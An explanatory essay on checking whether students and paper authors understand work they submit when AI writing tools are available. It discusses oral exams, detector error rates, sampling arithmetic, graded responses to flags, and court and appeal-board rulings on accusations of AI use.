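Five minutes is very short for an oral exam. In the course of 628 students described earlier, scores on two five-minute exams correlated at only 0.34. By the formula for averaging exams, five times as much questioning would raise the reliability to about 0.72. The short exams still give the teacher some information about everyone, so they suit a course in which every student needs a grade for explaining the work. She could use them to find the students who need a longer conversation.

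Students also can't avoid a random draw by rewording an essay, and being chosen doesn't imply suspicion. If the teacher draws a fifth of the class for each of six assignments, a student has a 74% chance of being questioned at least once, so most students would have a reason to read what they submit. But if two students understand equally little and the draw picks only one, only that one loses marks. A course that grades the answers should therefore question everyone at least once during the term.

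The institution can also use a random sample to estimate its own base rate, which it can't get from a sample of suspicious cases. It must correct for the test's errors:

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (share caught − false positive rate)

If the journal examines 200 authors at random and flags 54, or 27%, the estimated share who are bluffing is (0.27 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 10%. With only 200 authors, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%, even if the journal knows its test's error rates exactly. That range is wide, but an editor who had assumed that half of all authors were bluffing could still see that her assumption was wrong.

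An AI examiner makes it affordable to question every student, and staff can review a sample of the recordings afterwards. At Bar-Ilan, students took the exam in an unattended room, on locked workstations with two cameras running, and knew that staff might watch any recording. Sarne and colleagues report that reviewers found no violations in the recordings they sampled. This is more reassuring if the sample was large. If reviewers watch 30 random recordings and find no violations, cheating could still have occurred in up to about 10% of all sittings.

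Many teachers will instead question only the students whose work worries them. Mandernach (2026), in *What 'learning verification' means in practice*, recommends talking with the student for five to ten minutes, and telling students in the syllabus that any of them may have to explain any assignment. She argues that this takes less time than a misconduct case, which usually ends without a clear result, and that teachers see fewer worrying submissions by the middle of the term. She gives no figures, but a teacher could check both claims in one semester by keeping a log. The weakness is that choosing students by hunch singles them out much as a detector does. A teacher who has always thought a student weak may be suspicious the first time that student writes well.

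### What each result can justify

A response that can end a degree or a career needs much better evidence than one that does little harm if the flag was wrong, such as a conversation with the author.

| Result | Enough for | Not enough for |
|---|---|---|
| A detector flag or a watermark | A conversation; a request for drafts | A lower grade, a rejection or a misconduct finding |
| Poor answers in one short test | A second test with new questions | A rejection or a misconduct finding |
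| Poor answers in two tests, confirmed by a person | A lower grade where the course assesses understanding; rejection where a journal requires it | A finding that AI wrote the work |
| Drafts, chat logs or an admission showing forbidden AI use | A misconduct case | A finding that the author doesn't understand the work |
| Good answers | Credit for understanding | A finding that the author wrote the work or followed the rules |

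A second test can make a flag much more reliable. In the journal example, a second test with the same error rates would flag 81 of the 90 authors who don't understand their papers and 36 of the 180 who do. The share of flags that are correct would rise from 33% to 69%. This assumes that an author who fails unfairly once is no more likely than others to fail unfairly again. If half of the 180 failed again because they type slowly or struggle with English, only 47% of the double flags would be correct. The second test should use a different format as well as different questions. For example, an author who froze while speaking could answer in writing.

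When a student can't explain her submission, Mandernach advises the teacher to record the outcome as a grade and not as misconduct. This advice is sound because a grade is meant to report what the student has shown, and lowering it requires no finding that she lied. But Mandernach also says that the student's failure to explain her work is all the teacher needs to know to decide the grade. That is far too confident after one conversation, given error rates like greCAPTCHA's.

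Yavapai College in Arizona gives milder advice in *Validating Student Understanding in an AI-Enabled Environment*. It tells teachers to treat difficulty in explaining part of an assignment as a likely gap in learning, and to have the student correct and revise the work. This makes sense early in a course, when the student still has time to learn. For a final thesis, the teacher also has to decide whether the revised version counts, since otherwise a student could submit unread AI text and study it only if someone asks about it.

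A journal has less reason to teach its authors, but it should question the right co-author before it rejects a paper. Payan and colleagues say that a failed answer doesn't by itself show that an author can't verify the work, and that journals shouldn't treat it as breaking their rules.

For suspected violations, Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia propose a series of steps:

1. take no action;
2. ask for clarification;
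3. ask for a structured disclosure;
4. have people review the case;
5. impose a sanction.

Each step needs stronger evidence than the last, and a statistical report can never justify a sanction on its own. Detectors should also be able to return "insufficient evidence", because a forced guess about a 200-word abstract with no drafts would often be wrong when violations are rare.

### Badges and three-way sorting for greCAPTCHA scores

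The researchers in greCAPTCHA's trial disagreed about how journals should use the scores. One wanted published papers to carry badges based on score thresholds, with no human involved. Five preferred to sort papers into three groups, rejecting the worst automatically, screening the middle group further and sending the rest straight to reviewers. Seven stressed that people should oversee the decisions.

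In the example with 1,000 authors, three-way sorting might use the strictest and loosest cutoffs from the table:

| Group | Authors who understand | Authors who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected automatically | 9 | 42 |
| Screened further | 171 | 48 |
| Sent to reviewers | 720 | 10 |

This leaves 219 cases for further screening. Having a person also review the 51 automatic rejections would add less than a quarter to that work and could reverse the rejections of the nine authors who understand their papers. The extra work seems worth it for a decision this serious.

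A badge can still harm authors who understand their work, even though nobody loses a publication. If the journal gives one to everyone above the loosest cutoff, 270 authors won't get a badge. Two thirds of them understand their work, but readers will probably assume that they don't. Making the badge optional would reduce this harm, since readers couldn't tell whether an author without one had failed the test or never taken it.

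Participants also disagreed about whether reviewers should see the report. Several thought it would help, but one objected that a flag would "unnecessarily bias your reviewers". This is a serious risk when most flags are wrong, and an editor can avoid it by withholding the report until the reviews are in.

Another participant said that the exam is extra work for conscientious researchers and may not stop careless ones. A third said that having to take a half-hour exam would put them off submitting to a conference unless they really cared about it, and thought this might be good because conferences get too many papers. The exam could therefore reduce submissions even if its scores were poor, but it would also put off busy authors with good papers.

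### Accusations that went to appeal

Courts and appeal boards have mostly asked whether the institution considered all the evidence and followed its own rules. They have said much less about how accurate detectors are.

In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), the Supreme Court in Nassau County, a New York trial court, annulled a finding against a first-year student. Turnitin's detector had given his history essay an AI score of 100%. The student denied using AI. He had written the essay with help from a tutor in the university's support programme for autistic students. The university found him responsible and sent him to a plagiarism workshop. The next day his professor emailed him that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, and advised him to write back that the essay was not AI-written.

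The court held that this email undermined the accusation. It also found that the university had given the student no chance to bring an adviser, had ignored results from two other detectors that classified the essay as human-written, and had let the same official decide both the case and the appeal. The judge ordered the university to clear the student's record. The ruling doesn't establish that Turnitin was wrong. But a university that accepts one detector's score as evidence can't reasonably refuse to consider scores from others, even though a student who tries several detectors can usually choose the result he likes best.

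Dutch students can appeal to the Council of State, which issued three rulings on AI in the summer of 2026. According to Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026), a marketing student in Groningen had ChatGPT reorganize his reference list, and it introduced errors. He admitted this at once and produced an earlier, correct version. The examiners still found fraud because they assumed that AI had invented three sources that were cited in the thesis but missing from the list. The judge searched for the sources and found a match for all three. Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court* adds that the Council told the programme to lower the mark for such a mistake rather than punish the student.

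The other two students lost. One, in Rotterdam, had AI compile whole reference lists for two assignments. Her course allowed AI only with a full declaration of the prompts and how she had used the answers, but she submitted no declaration for one assignment and an incomplete one for the other. The second student, in Maastricht, who had dyslexia, blamed false references on a poor internet connection and incomplete notes. When she submitted the notes, the judge couldn't find the errors in them. Erasmus Magazine reports that the judge had no conclusive proof but thought fraud the best explanation. That seems to fall short of the standard the Council set in the same rulings, proof beyond reasonable doubt, because the best of several explanations may still be only 60% likely.

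In another Maastricht case, the university used both kinds of check. Turnitin gave a law student's paper a 100% probability of AI use, and tutors then questioned her about it. Maastricht University's College van Beroep voor de Examens (2026), its appeal board for exams, held that even a score of 100% can't decide a case on its own. It upheld the finding of fraud because she also couldn't adequately explain core concepts or reconstruct her main argument, her written English was much better than her spoken English, and the examiner considered the paper's structure mechanical.

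The student replied that the conversation had come more than a month after the assignment, that the accusation made her nervous, and that writers have time to choose their words. The board accepted that delay could explain forgotten phrases but not forgotten core concepts. That distinction is fair and would support a low grade, but it is weaker support for concluding that AI wrote the paper, because students also failed to explain their own work before ChatGPT existed. The gap between her written and spoken English is even weaker evidence, because many people who write carefully in a second language would show the same gap. The faculty voided all her assessments for that part of the course and barred her from the resit, which are serious penalties to base on evidence that fits more than one explanation.

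Other disputes have been decided both for and against students. A senior at the University of Houston-Downtown successfully appealed an F for supposedly AI-generated work, as Wallace (2026) reports in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*. In Dubai, a court upheld a master's student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis, according to Ali, in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme*. That case included fabricated references, which anyone can check without a detector. A student who goes to court can also lose her privacy. Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) reports that a student suing the University of Michigan can't do so under a pseudonym.

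Institutions can prevent many of these disputes by giving authors a specific claim to answer. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia point out that nobody can rebut a score of 0.87, because it is not a claim. A better notice would identify the rule, the passage and the forbidden use, and include the evidence and the check's error rate on similar writing. The student could then produce an earlier reference list, as the student in Groningen did.

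To appeal the result of an oral exam, the author needs the questions, her answers and the reasons for the marks. Church and colleagues note that an examiner's judgment is hard to audit without a full transcript, and that even a transcript leaves out gestures and tone. The institution should therefore record the exam if the author agrees, and someone who took no part in the first decision should hear any appeal. If the author says the examiner misunderstood her answer, that person can read the answer and ask her the question again.
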